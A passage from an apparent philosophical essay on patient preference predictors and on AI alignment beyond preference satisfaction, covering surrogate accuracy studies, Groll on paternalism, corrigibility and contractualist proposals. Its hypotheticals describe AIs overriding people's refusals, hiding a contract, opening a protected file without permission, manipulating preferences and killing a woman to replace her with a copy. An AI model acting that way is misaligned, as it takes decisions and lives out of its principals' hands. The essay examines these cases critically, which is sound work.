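In many countries, a relative who decides for someone like S, called the *surrogate*, is supposed to use *substituted judgement*, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what she would have decided and a moral claim that it is right to act on the answer. A machine could help answer the factual question without supporting the moral claim.

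### How often relatives are right

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their review from the year before, which covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 imaginary scenarios. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and the doctors want to know whether to revive her if her heart stops. Patients said what they would want in such situations, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

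Surrogates patients had chosen predicted their choices no better than relatives the law would have appointed. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help either. *I Wish I Knew*, an article on what older adults know about their partners' wishes, reports that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to admit they don't know. Surrogates may err partly because people assume others are like them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners' decisions. The participants expected their partners to decide much as they themselves would.

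These figures come from healthy or at least competent people answering hypothetical questions, because nobody can check the answer with an unconscious patient. Real surrogates are also frightened and grieving, so they may do worse. Even a surrogate who knew exactly what the patient used to want could be wrong about what the patient wants now. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a review of the research found that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences unpredictably.

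### Predicting from what other people want

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule, based on surveys of the American public, that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. Surrogates did better in these scenarios than in the full review, probably because these were easier.

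Knowing the patient did not make surrogates more accurate overall than a rule that follows the majority, but the two methods could still fail different people. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of adults would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If we apply the rule to 100 patients with the same mix of preferences, it is right about the 75 who would refuse treatment and wrong about all 25 who would not. It is wrong about the same minority every time, and here they would die against their wishes. If families are also right 75 per cent of the time, whatever the patient wants, they make just as many mistakes but get about 19 of those 25 right.

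The *patient preference predictor*, which Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014, would reduce this problem by sorting people more finely. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health and attitudes, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which preferences, and use the pattern to predict what a patient who had not taken part would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) lists three ways Rid and Wendler thought hospitals might use the prediction. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives. It could also be a weak default, which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

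### A model trained on one person's words

Earp and colleagues want to predict what S would choose from what S herself has written. They call the result a "digital psychological twin", and it would work roughly as follows:

1. *Permission.* Ideally, the patient agrees in advance and says what nobody may use, such as old social media posts that no longer reflect her views. If she did not, her surrogate might agree for her.
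2. *Data.* Developers gather her emails, blog posts and medical records. She may also have answered questions about imaginary illnesses, or made a series of choices designed to reveal what she would give up for what.
3. *Fine-tuning.* They take a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of general text and train it further on hers. They can repeat the medical material more often to make it count for more.
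4. *Questions.* Once she can no longer decide, doctors describe her condition and ask the model which treatment she would want, how strongly, and how far she would want her family involved.
5. *Recommendation.* Her surrogate and doctors weigh the answer with whatever else they know. It should come with an estimate of its reliability, since language models can sound confident without good grounds.

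The two predictors could disagree about S. A survey might show that most young women with her background would refuse the feeding tube, while her own writing suggests she would want to keep it.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalised model isn't useful, whether or not the patient wrote about what she would want. If she did, her family should read her own words and check when she wrote them and whether she was joking. If she didn't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's text and present them in her voice. Marchegiani would instead have AI search a patient's files and show relevant passages word for word.

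This seems right about how to present the evidence, but the argument leaves out an intermediate case. S might have left hundreds of faint clues that would individually mean little to a relative. A model might be able to combine them well, but that would need to be tested.

### What the tests have found

The language-model version remains untested. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues write that they are still working on a prototype. The closest study to a direct test used other machine-learning methods. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and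 a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The best was right 70.6 per cent of the time about people whose data it had not trained on.

That is close to the 68 per cent in the older review, and it concerns a single yes-or-no question. How impressive it is depends on how evenly people's answers divide. If 65 in 100 wanted resuscitation, for example, a model that predicted "yes" for everyone would be right 65 per cent of the time. Still, the model was more accurate than partners, and the comparison is fair because both made predictions about the same people.

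Supporters often cite a more striking figure of 85 per cent. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the interviews to language models, which then predicted those people's answers to survey questions. Earp and colleagues suggest that a medical version with about 85 per cent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. But they explain elsewhere in the article that the figure is relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80 per cent of the time, a score of 85 per cent would mean that the model matched 68 per cent of their answers. The questions were also mostly about social attitudes, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model would predict S's choices more accurately than S's husband would.

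Marchegiani adds that those models were given each transcript as input when they answered, which would be hard to do with years of someone's emails. More personal detail may also help less than one would expect. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) states in its subtitle that "richer personas fail to deliver individual fidelity". Predictors will probably come to outperform relatives on average, since relatives set a low standard, but nobody has yet shown this for the range of decisions that patients like S face.

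### Whether a correct prediction is a decision

Some critics would object even to a perfect predictor. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, wrote that it is a mistake to treat an advance directive as just very good evidence of what someone would choose. They call a directive "performative", meaning that someone who signs one makes a choice and does not just report a preference. They likewise call a competent patient's informed choice at the time of treatment "an act of will". If I correctly predict that you would lend me your car, you still have not lent it to me. I might reasonably take it anyway to drive your child to hospital while you are on a plane, but I would be relying on the emergency and on what I know of you, and I should not tell anyone that you gave permission.

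Another objection is that statistical predictions can disregard the patient's own reasons. Suppose Jane is an elderly and devout Catholic who thinks her faith should affect her treatment but her age should not. A statistical model will use both if both improve its predictions. Critics argue that even a correct prediction fails to respect her, because it is based on what is typical of a group and not on how she would have made up her mind. They compare this to a court holding a bus company liable for an accident only because a blue bus was involved and the company owns 99 per cent of the town's blue buses.

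Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler defend the population-based predictor against both complaints. They point out that it uses Jane's age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for treating her in a certain way. The predictor need not assume that her age caused her preference or that she could not have chosen differently. The comparison with the bus company fails because a court presumes that the company is not liable unless the evidence shows otherwise. There is no such presumption when nobody knows what Jane wanted and neither treatment is medically better. They also ask us to imagine a game show in which you win a million dollars if your spouse correctly guesses your medical preferences. Most of us would want our spouse to use whatever method worked best.

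These replies largely answer the complaint about reasons. We do not usually think a surrogate has wronged a patient by correctly remembering what she wanted but forgetting why. The game show is a less convincing guide to medicine, because only the accuracy of the guess matters in it. You would probably not want someone to gain the right to choose your treatment just by guessing your preferences best.

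Jardas and colleagues argue that the predictor cannot take decision-making authority away from a patient who is unable to make decisions. They think we can still help her life go as she would have wanted, but that how the surrogate chooses her treatment is not part of her life. They imagine an unconscious woman who had asked that nobody consider her place of birth when deciding for her. The predictor has a 75 per cent chance of being right about what she would choose if it uses that information, and a 55 per cent chance if it doesn't. In their view, respect for her autonomy favours using the information, and her request is a separate consideration that may sometimes matter more.

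This seems too quick. The woman could make decisions when she made the request, and the request was about what others might do in her name. If a request loses its authority once the person can no longer repeat it, then so does an advance directive, which people write for exactly that situation. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds the defence convincing against earlier objections but raises another autonomy-based objection, which concerns people's preferences about how others predict what they want. Earp and colleagues would answer it by letting people choose whether the predictor is used for them. That works for people who are asked in time, but most people never complete an advance directive.

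The disagreement has narrowed somewhat. McFarland (2025) reports that the philosopher Marco Annoni thinks predictors categorically fail to respect autonomy, because autonomy is more than getting what one prefers. According to Funer and Hempeler, Earp and colleagues have since agreed that autonomy is more than this, but hold that respect for it comes in degrees. Both sides accept that doctors should first follow what a patient has said she wants, then what she would probably want, and only then what would be best for her.

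Funer and Hempeler conclude that AI should be used more to help people plan ahead. Planning would be better than prediction if it worked, but Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that it influences end-of-life decisions or makes patients more likely to get the care they wanted. Hospitals will still have many patients for whom a prediction is the best available evidence.

### Two patients who get the same treatment

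Suppose Greta and Irene are both unconscious with pneumonia after a stroke. Each would want doctors to try a ventilator for two weeks and stop if she was no better. Greta has no family and left no instructions, so her doctors follow a predictor. Irene had appointed her friend Paul, who knows her well and tells the doctors what she would want. Both women get the treatment they would have chosen.

As far as the treatment goes, Irene's and Greta's values are equally satisfied. But only Irene decided who would speak for her. When Paul agrees to the ventilator, he uses authority she gave him. Greta gave nobody that authority, so her doctors are making a decision for her, though a well-informed one. Writing "patient consented" in her notes would be misleading.

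This does not mean they have wronged her. They had to do something, and the alternatives were their own preferences or a general policy. Whether Greta authorised the method matters here, not whether a human or a machine made the prediction. A distant cousin with the legal right to decide would have had no more authority from her than the predictor did. If she had signed a form choosing the predictor, its recommendation would have had the same kind of backing as Paul's. If she had forbidden anyone to use it, her doctors would have wronged her by relying on it, even though the treatment was the one she wanted.

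If Paul is right 68 per cent of the time and a future predictor is right 85 per cent of the time, leaving the decision to people like Paul means that 17 more patients in every 100 get treatment they would not have wanted. Irene may have appointed him because she trusted him to know her wishes. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still put family involvement first when relatives do not know what the patient wants. Irene should therefore hear how often surrogates are wrong before she chooses one. If she still wants Paul, perhaps because he can question the doctors and she would rather a friend decided, the predictor's greater accuracy is no reason to remove him.

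### When the patient is awake

Now suppose that Irene is awake, understands her condition and refuses an operation. A predictor trained on her whole life gives a 95 per cent chance that she really wants the operation, and frightened patients' answers match their settled wishes only 80 per cent of the time. If her refusal counts only as independent evidence of what she wants, the odds in favour of the operation fall from 19:1 to 19:4. That is still a probability of about 83 per cent, so a surgeon who wanted only to match her values would operate.

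Almost everyone would call that an assault. Irene's refusal is evidence of what she wants, but it also settles whether the surgeon may operate. *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* uses the term "sovereign domain" for the decisions that are properly a person's own, and an operation on Irene's body clearly falls within hers. Her right to decide does not depend on her being the best judge, as Darwall said of the daughter and her broccoli. Greta's doctors could rely on a prediction because she had made no decision for it to override.

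It is also unclear what the predictor is more accurate about. If it predicts what Irene would say after a week's thought, the surgeon can usually give her the week. If it predicts that she would be glad afterwards, he can tell her so and let her take that into account. If it predicts what fits her deepest values, it resembles the idealised advisers discussed earlier. Earp and colleagues accept this last aim even for unconscious patients. They think a predictor should not rule out intravenous drugs merely because a morbid fear of needles had stopped the patient from agreeing to them when she was competent. That may be kind to someone who will never feel the needle, but it means doctors could claim to respect an unconscious woman's autonomy while giving her a treatment she would have refused.

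A patient's ability to decide can also come and go with pain, drugs or confusion. If a predictor is accurate, doctors could be tempted to judge a patient incapable because she disagrees with it. They would need to assess her understanding of the choice before seeing the prediction. If she is likely to be lucid tomorrow and the treatment can wait, they should ask her then.

A predictor could still be useful to Irene while she is awake. *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* considers whether simulating people's minds could help them make important decisions about their own lives. Other researchers, whom Earp and colleagues cite, suggest that a model could draft an advance directive for the person to correct. Irene might read that she would refuse a ventilator, realise that this was true of her at thirty but not now, and cross it out. The model would have helped her to decide, even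 though its prediction was wrong. If she signed the draft without reading it, she would have decided little more than Greta did.

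## Whether survival and authority can be counted among a person's values

One simple explanation of why the surgeon may not operate on Irene is that she wants to decide for herself what happens to her body, and a predictor that covers only whether she wants the operation leaves out that wish. We could also say that Ana died because her AI's list left out her wish to stay alive. The *inclusion reply* generalises from such cases, holding that survival and authority are among people's values, so a system that satisfied all their values would already protect both.

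There is decent evidence that people have these values. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) cites surveys in which the public consistently wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and an experiment in which everyday applications that seemed to act on their own made people feel their freedom was threatened. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that restricting people's choices can make a task feel less meaningful even when they do it better. In the paper's own study, people reading advice chose an AI adviser that shared their reasons more often than one that shared their conclusions, but this preference weakened when they considered situations that gave the adviser more autonomy. So people seem to care about how they reach a decision as well as what they decide.

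The reply also raises a problem for its critics. Suppose someone claims that an AI has wronged a woman who does not mind what it did, and who would not mind after any amount of learning and thought. It is hard to see whose complaint this is. The critic seems to be judging her life by a standard she rejects, as paternalists do. If she would mind, then the AI has not satisfied her values. Either way, it seems that an AI cannot satisfy all her values and still wrong her.

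Some alignment researchers have applied similar reasoning to the off switch. An AI that served a person's preferences about what it was doing at that moment would shut down when she pressed the button, because she would want it to. It would only need to make the easy prediction that people dislike being ignored by their machines, whereas the robot in the off-switch game needs to be unsure of the person's goals.

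### People who do not mind

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), pointed out that many of our desires are conditional on our being alive. I want dinner tomorrow if I am alive then, but that desire need not give me a reason to stay alive. He called other desires *categorical*. Someone who wants to finish a book or see her daughter grow up has a reason to go on living, because death would prevent it.

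Suppose Marta, who is seventy-eight, no longer has any categorical desires, meaning desires that give her a reason to stay alive. She enjoys her meals and her garden, but she has no plans, and the thought of dying in her sleep does not trouble her. If an AI killed her painlessly one night, it would frustrate none of her desires, because she wanted tomorrow's lunch only if she was alive to eat it.

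A defender of the inclusion reply can say that hardly anybody is like Marta. Most people who claim not to mind dying would object if someone came to kill them, and that objection shows what they value. This is probably true, so the reply protects far more people than Marta's case might suggest. The defender could add that if Marta really has no objection, her death is not bad for her. But even if we accept that, the AI has murdered her. She never gave it permission to kill her, and not minding death is different from giving permission. Similarly, a doctor who poisoned only patients who had told a friend they did not mind dying would not be excused by having chosen those patients.

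Williams took his title from a play about Elina Makropulos, who is 342 years old. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three centuries, but she has become bored and cold, and she finally refuses to take it and dies. According to Hauskeller's summary in *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021), Williams thought that any greatly extended life would eventually reach this stage, and that it would be better to die before then. Most critics have rejected this, and CelestAI, which can remove a person's boredom, would presumably agree with them. The inclusion reply depends less on whether everyone would end up like Elina than on whether anyone could. A machine that controlled her supply might work out, a week before she did, that she had nothing left to live for. If it then withheld the elixir, it would satisfy her values about as well as she did by refusing it, but it would take the decision to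 stop away from her.

Other people place little value on their own authority. In *Servility and self-respect*, Hill (1991, first published 1973) asks what is wrong with servility, given that servile people seem to sacrifice only their own interests. His best-known example is the Deferential Wife. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy and proud to live this way. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) describes the fault as a failure to appreciate one's equal basic rights, either because one is unaware of them or because one values them too little.

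The defender would naturally answer that the wife should be left alone, and much of this answer is right. Nobody should force her to choose her own curtains, and an AI that tried to rid her of her deference would be ignoring her authority too. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may resist what someone says she wants for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and what procedure anyone should use to decide this, but it leaves both questions open.

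But suppose she says no when the boxes are half packed for another move. By her own settled values, her reluctance counts for less than her husband's wish to go. A system that served those values would treat her refusal as a lapse, much as Yudkowsky's AI treats Fred's hatred of Steve, and keep packing. Someone who recognised her authority would stop and ask whether she meant it. If she did, they would not move her, even though she had never thought her own refusals important.

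Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* gives a strong reason to doubt a reply the defender might make, that the deferential wife would value her authority if she thought about it properly. He grants that most real women in unequal relationships are choosing the best of bad options, so he stipulates that nobody is coercing the wife and that she would defer even if she had better alternatives. She may have reflected on her role, endorsed it and acquired it through the same kind of upbringing that gives other people their deepest values. Human psychology is so malleable that no plausible account of a person's true self can rule out deference. One could still insist that her deference rests on false beliefs about what matters, but that would explain her protection by the truth about what matters rather than by her own values.

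Garnett thinks the wife may choose deference autonomously, but that the life she chooses is still less autonomous. He defines deference as a disposition to treat another person's desires as weighty reasons, whatever those desires are. An AI could take the husband's place, and perhaps already has for users who ask an assistant whether they may shower. These people may be entitled to live this way, but they are also entitled to stop. An AI that respects this entitlement only if they value it gives the least protection to those who defer most.

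### When a refusal is only one consideration

For people who do value their authority, the difficulty is how much weight to give it. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes a stroke patient called Bob who needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands that the surgery has minimal risks and large benefits, but he refuses it because he does not think it is worth the risk. His doctor operates anyway. She may have taken his refusal very seriously but decided that other considerations outweighed it.

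Suppose an AI decides whether to operate by weighing only Bob's own values. The years he would gain are worth 100 to him, while the risk counts 5 against operating and being overridden counts 60, so operating comes out 35 ahead. If he cared more about deciding for himself, so that being overridden counted 120, the AI would not operate. But if the tube would then give him twice as many good years, worth 200, the AI would operate again. Whatever finite weight Bob gives to deciding for himself, a large enough benefit will lead the AI to override him. The replacement arithmetic had the same result for the wish to live.

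The defender's best answer is that values don't have to be added up. Ana might say that no number of good reviews could make it all right to kill her. That is an intelligible thing to value, and a system that traded her life for enough reviews would have misunderstood her. Most of the alignment papers in Smart and colleagues' sample maximise a single score, but researchers chose to represent values that way. Limits that nothing can outweigh would more accurately represent what many people care about.

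Whether these limits conflict can depend on how they are worded. Suppose Bob has two, that he stays alive and that nobody operates on him against his will. If he refuses the tube, the AI can't secure both. The conflict disappears if the first limit forbids the AI to kill Bob rather than requiring that he survive. The AI can then keep within both limits by offering the operation and accepting his answer.

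Risk is harder to handle, because an absolute limit on killing Ana, like an infinite penalty for her death, would stop the AI from driving her anywhere. A rule could instead allow any trip with a risk below one in a million. But a thousand trips a year for fifty years, each with a risk of one in five million, would add up to about a 1 per cent chance that the AI kills her. The AI's designers could cap the total yearly risk, but somebody would still have to choose the cap. It is most sensible to tell Ana the risk and let her decide whether to get into the car, as people do with human drivers. So even a limit that protects her life seems to need her authority to be workable.

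### Wanting oneself to go on

Suppose Ana is a patient in a clinic run by an AI. She reads on a screen that tonight the AI will replace the patient in room 4 with an exact copy, and she feels sorry for the patient. Then she sees that her own room is room 4. She already knew what would happen to that patient, but she is frightened now because she has learned that she is the patient.

Ana's wish to go on living is a *self-referring preference*, one that is about the person who has it. If her copy also says "I want to go on", each of them wants a different woman to survive, though they use the same words. No description of Ana, however detailed, can replace the "I", because the copy would fit it equally well. An AI that had learned Ana's values as a set of descriptions could therefore replace her with the copy without counting this as a loss, even if it gave her survival the highest possible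 priority. A machine in an assistance game could do the same.

The defender can answer that values often refer to particular individuals. Stephen wanted Helen back, and the AI that gave him someone more suitable had not satisfied him. An accurate model of Ana's values would refer to Ana herself, and to satisfy those values the AI would have to keep track of one living woman over time, much as we can tell Parfit's two white billiard balls apart only by watching where each one goes.

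That answer seems right in principle but is hard to carry out. We know roughly how to build a model of a person, by training a system to imitate her. We know much less about how to build a goal that refers to her. Suppose developers train an AI for a year on Ana's approval. It could learn the goal of satisfying Ana herself, or the goal of satisfying whoever lives in her house and behaves like her. Both goals would have earned the same score every day, because nobody replaced Ana during the year. The developers could add imaginary cases in which the two goals call for different actions, or explain in words which one they mean. A system that has learned from human writing would probably understand the explanation, but it could understand whom Ana means by "me" without aiming to satisfy that particular person.

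Ana would also have to decide whether she means the woman with this brain or whoever stands in Relation R to her, and she may never have done so. Idealising her makes this harder, because when the wiser Ana-Plus says "I want to go on", she wants Ana-Plus to go on, and the AI has to turn that into a wish about Ana.

Time causes a further difficulty. Once the copy exists, she wants to go on living and does, so her values are satisfied. Only Ana's earlier wish is unmet, and Ana is dead. The defender has to say that the outcome should still be judged by Ana's original values, which is the kind of choice that Carroll and colleagues' model leaves open. That choice is reasonable for a killing, since otherwise anyone could cancel a victim's complaint by creating someone who did not share it, but it does not come from Ana's values or the copy's.

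### Making decisions happen and leaving them alone

An AI that serves Ana's wish to decide for herself has a reason to make sure that she makes decisions. If it counted her decisions, it would ask her many trivial questions, such as which typeface to use for the programme. If it counted only important decisions, it would have a reason to let the theatre booking fall into doubt so that she could rescue it. If it measured whether she felt in control, it could give her choices whose outcome it had already arranged. The research that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites concerns perceived autonomy, which an AI can increase without giving up any control.

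A more careful measure would still be unreliable when one decision threatens other decisions. Suppose Ana wants to sign a contract that gives a producer the final say over her next ten operas, in return for money she would enjoy spending. If the AI hides the contract until the offer expires, she loses one decision and keeps ten, so the AI has done well by a measure of how much she decides. Darwall's bystander case had the same structure, except that the decisions belonged to different people. An AI that respected Ana would warn her about the clause and then let her sign.

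In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch separates two things that people want from autonomy: *nonalienation*, which roughly means that a person's life fits her own values, and *sovereignty*, which means that she is the one who decides. Satisfying a person's values gives her nonalienation almost by definition. Sovereignty can also be treated as a good that a life has more or less of, and Enoch writes elsewhere that an autonomous life is, other things being equal, better for being autonomous. But treating sovereignty this way creates a problem when someone else tries to increase it for her.

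The defender has a good answer here as well. Ana may want the AI not to take her decisions from her, rather than want a life with as many decisions as possible. If so, the AI satisfies her wish by not interfering and frustrates it by hiding the contract, however many choices she would have later. Wishes about how others treat us are ordinary. For example, a man who wants his wife not to read his diary would not want her to read it today, even if that made her less tempted to read it next year.

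Groll would still ask what role the wish plays when the AI decides what to do. He distinguishes two ways in which a person's will can be decisive. It is *substantively* decisive when it is one of the considerations and outweighs the rest. It is *structurally* decisive when it settles the matter, so that the others no longer need weighing. Suppose Bob's operation would have helped him only a little, and his doctor leaves him alone because his refusal tipped the balance. She does what he wants because he wants it. Parfit thought that by helping people to achieve their aims in this way, we respect their autonomy and avoid paternalism. Groll disagrees, because a doctor can treat Bob's will as decisive in the wrong way. She would have operated if the benefit had been a little larger, so she never accepted that the decision was his. (For a patient who cannot make the decision, Groll thinks that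 weighing is appropriate. Her wishes still count for something, but they do not settle what the doctor may do.)

Groll also describes Sabina, who pays off her friend Ernest's debts without considering whether he wants her to. Ernest badly wanted her help and had not got round to asking. She satisfied his values by luck, and her attitude to him was still paternalistic. In a second version, Ernest has never considered whether anyone might pay his debts, so he has no wish about it that she could frustrate. Similarly, a fast AI could often act before Ana had formed a view. The defender can say that Ana has a general wish to be asked first, which covers things she has not thought of yet. Most people probably do have such a wish, though they would not want an AI to ask about everything.

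### Whether this is still value satisfaction

If values can include absolute limits, references to particular people and wishes about the AI's own conduct, the inclusion reply can in theory handle the cases of Bob, the copy and the contract. Nobody has shown how to get a machine to acquire such values reliably. The reply doesn't work for Marta or the Deferential Wife, because they lack the values that would have to protect them.

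In one sense, the enlarged reply is still about value satisfaction. The AI's behaviour is part of the world, so a world in which it leaves Ana's decisions alone matches her values. But we can rewrite any moral rule as a preference in this way. A rule against lying to Ana, for example, becomes her preference for worlds in which nobody lies to her. A defender who can add such preferences freely will never lose the argument about Ana, but the list of her values will then repeat everything that respect would have required. That makes it hard to tell whether the AI should leave her decisions alone because she values this or because respect requires it.

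Counting survival and authority among a person's values also changes what a designer has to build. Value satisfaction first looked attractive because it separated the goal from the means. Once a system had learned what Ana wanted the world to be like, it could search for the best way to get there. A system with the enlarged goal cannot choose between two states of the world by comparing the states alone. It also has to take into account how each came about, whether the woman in the house is the same woman, and whose decision it was. A designer could represent this goal by scoring whole histories of the world, but very few of the systems that learn from people's choices have goals of that sort.

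The two explanations of Ana's protection can also lead to different results later, even if they lead to the same result today. If the AI holds back only because Ana wishes to decide for herself, it could remove that reason by persuading her, a little each week, that deciding is tiresome. Kanwal and Tran make the related point that expressed preferences cannot show whether a system respected someone's agency or got her agreement by shaping what she wanted. The defender can add a limit against changing Ana's values in ways she has not agreed to. That would help, but Lars agreed to everything, so the defender would also need to explain when Ana's agreement is her own.

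Designers can give a machine a rule without first finding that rule in someone's values. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify nearly any goal so that the AI lets people change it through designated channels. This concerns updates to the AI's goal and would not by itself stop a machine from moving the Deferential Wife to another city. But a designer could similarly require an AI to stop when she says no, without first finding out how much she values her own refusal.

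## Proposals that give people standing beyond their values

A rule that makes an AI stop when the Deferential Wife says no gives her *standing*, a claim on how the AI treats her that does not depend on how much she values it. Some researchers would put such claims at the centre of alignment instead of adding them to a system that otherwise satisfies preferences. They disagree about whether the claims should come from norms people have agreed on, from boundaries between one person's affairs and another's, or from a fuller account of what people value. Most of this work is still argument, though researchers have tested a few parts of it.

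### The ideal of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the usual approach to alignment *preferentist* and break it down into four theses:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a single numerical score can represent those preferences.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, the average score of an act's possible results weighted by how likely each one is, and AI systems should do the same.
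- An AI that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI that serves many people should do this for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the claim about how people act by pointing out that human errors are systematic. For example, people fear a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. Behaviour alone cannot show whether someone is pursuing her goals badly or expertly avoiding them. The researchers also think people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. If so, Ana's preferences are evidence of what matters to her, and an AI should not treat them as the goal itself.

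The standard argument for maximising expected utility is that a trader could exploit any agent without a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes, by offering it a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. But an agent with gaps in its ranking can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

Such gaps might protect people. Suppose Ana's AI gets a score for each day's task and tries to maximise its total over a year. Helping her revise the opera usually scores 6 and keeping the house tidy scores 9, so the AI would gain by persuading her to stop asking for help with the opera. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an AI that ranks different ways of doing what she has asked but does not rank a year of one set of requests against a year of another. It would help with the opera as well as it could and have no reason to steer her towards housework. It would also have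 no reason to replace her with someone who made easier requests, although the design does not forbid this. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to engineer such an AI at scale.

An AI that serves one person for years also has to deal with changes in her preferences. If Ana changes her mind because she has learned something, the AI can aim at her informed preferences. But her preferences may also drift, or she may take up the violin in order to come to love it, and then neither her earlier nor her later preferences are better informed. If the AI combined her preferences from every stage of her life, it would have to decide how much weight to give her past and future selves. It would also be treating her as a series of moments rather than as one person who plans and acts over time.

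Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant should follow the norms of its role. It still learns what Ana prefers, but the norms determine what it does with that knowledge. A good assistant allows that it may have misunderstood her. If she must choose between options she cannot rank, it helps her understand them without trying to optimise her life. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm other people.

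Ana's AI broke these norms before it killed her, when it began to treat her worrying and revising as obstacles to remove. A good assistant would have told her that the theatre needed a finished score by January and asked what she wanted to do. Its role would also rule out killing her, because an assistant does not get to decide whether the person it assists should live.

Developers may already be doing something like this. When they pay people to compare two answers, they usually ask which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one the rater would personally like to receive. Although developers describe this as training on preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it amounts to training on the norms of a role. That seems fair for paid raters who follow instructions, but much less so for a user's thumbs-up. Neither kind of rating shows that an assistant would keep to its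 role if it were able to take over.

### Norms that people negotiate

Somebody has to decide what an assistant's role includes, and most AI systems affect more people than their users. The usual way to serve a group is to maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, an approach supported by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If an AI and all the people it serves maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone else does, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. If such an AI can also create new people and count their utilities, the eight people in the house are again at risk.

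Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people's preferences have gaps, and that comparing one person's gains with another's requires a moral judgement that utility theory cannot supply. They add that no single AI could compute the best plan for everyone, and that nobody with a realistic chance of building one has an incentive to make it serve all of humanity impartially.

Under their *contractualist* alternative, the people an AI affects would negotiate the norms it follows. They favour the more demanding version, in which nobody could reasonably reject any of the norms. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted stories. An AI that added up their preferences would generate the stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably object, and a norm could give them a veto. Similarly, the eight people could reject a norm that let an AI kill them to make room for others,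 and adding more replacements would not weaken their objection.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe what an AI of this kind might compute. For each arrangement, it would estimate how much better off each person would be than with no deal, and then multiply the gains together. Suppose Ana and her brother share an AI:

| What the AI does | Ana's gain | Her brother's gain | Sum | Product |
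|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides its time equally | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Mostly helps her brother | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Sells Ana's piano to help her brother | −5 | 20 | 15 | No deal |

Adding the gains favours selling the piano. Multiplying them favours dividing the time equally, and Ana would never join a deal that left her worse off.

However, the formula does not protect Ana from her own values. If the AI scores only the four outcomes on her original list, replacing her still counts as a gain *for Ana*. She is safe only if the AI needs her actual agreement, which she would refuse to give.

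Real negotiation is slow, so Levine and colleagues would let an AI use faster substitutes. It could follow a rule that people had settled earlier, or simulate the bargain they would strike. It would choose the method with the greatest expected benefit after accounting for the time and effort it takes. They tested this by giving four language models 240 situations an AI agent might face. In half of them, the AI had to break a familiar rule to benefit everyone involved. Models told to apply rules did badly on those cases. Models told to simulate a bargain got nearly everything right but wrote the most, and models that first chose a method fell between the two.

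The researchers wrote the answer key themselves, based on the deal they thought the parties would accept, so the test shows that models can follow the method but not that the method is right. The hard cases should also worry Ana. In one, an AI cannot reach a collaborator and has to decide whether to open her protected file without permission. It simulates the bargain and opens the file if she would have agreed. That may be reasonable when someone is out of reach and little is at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept hypothetical agreement, partly because no real agreement covers every case. But Ana was asleep in her own house, and her AI could have waited until morning and asked her. Levine and colleagues leave open when an AI should go back to the people themselves, which is the part of the method that matters most to Ana.

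### People who bargain from weakness, or for bad ends

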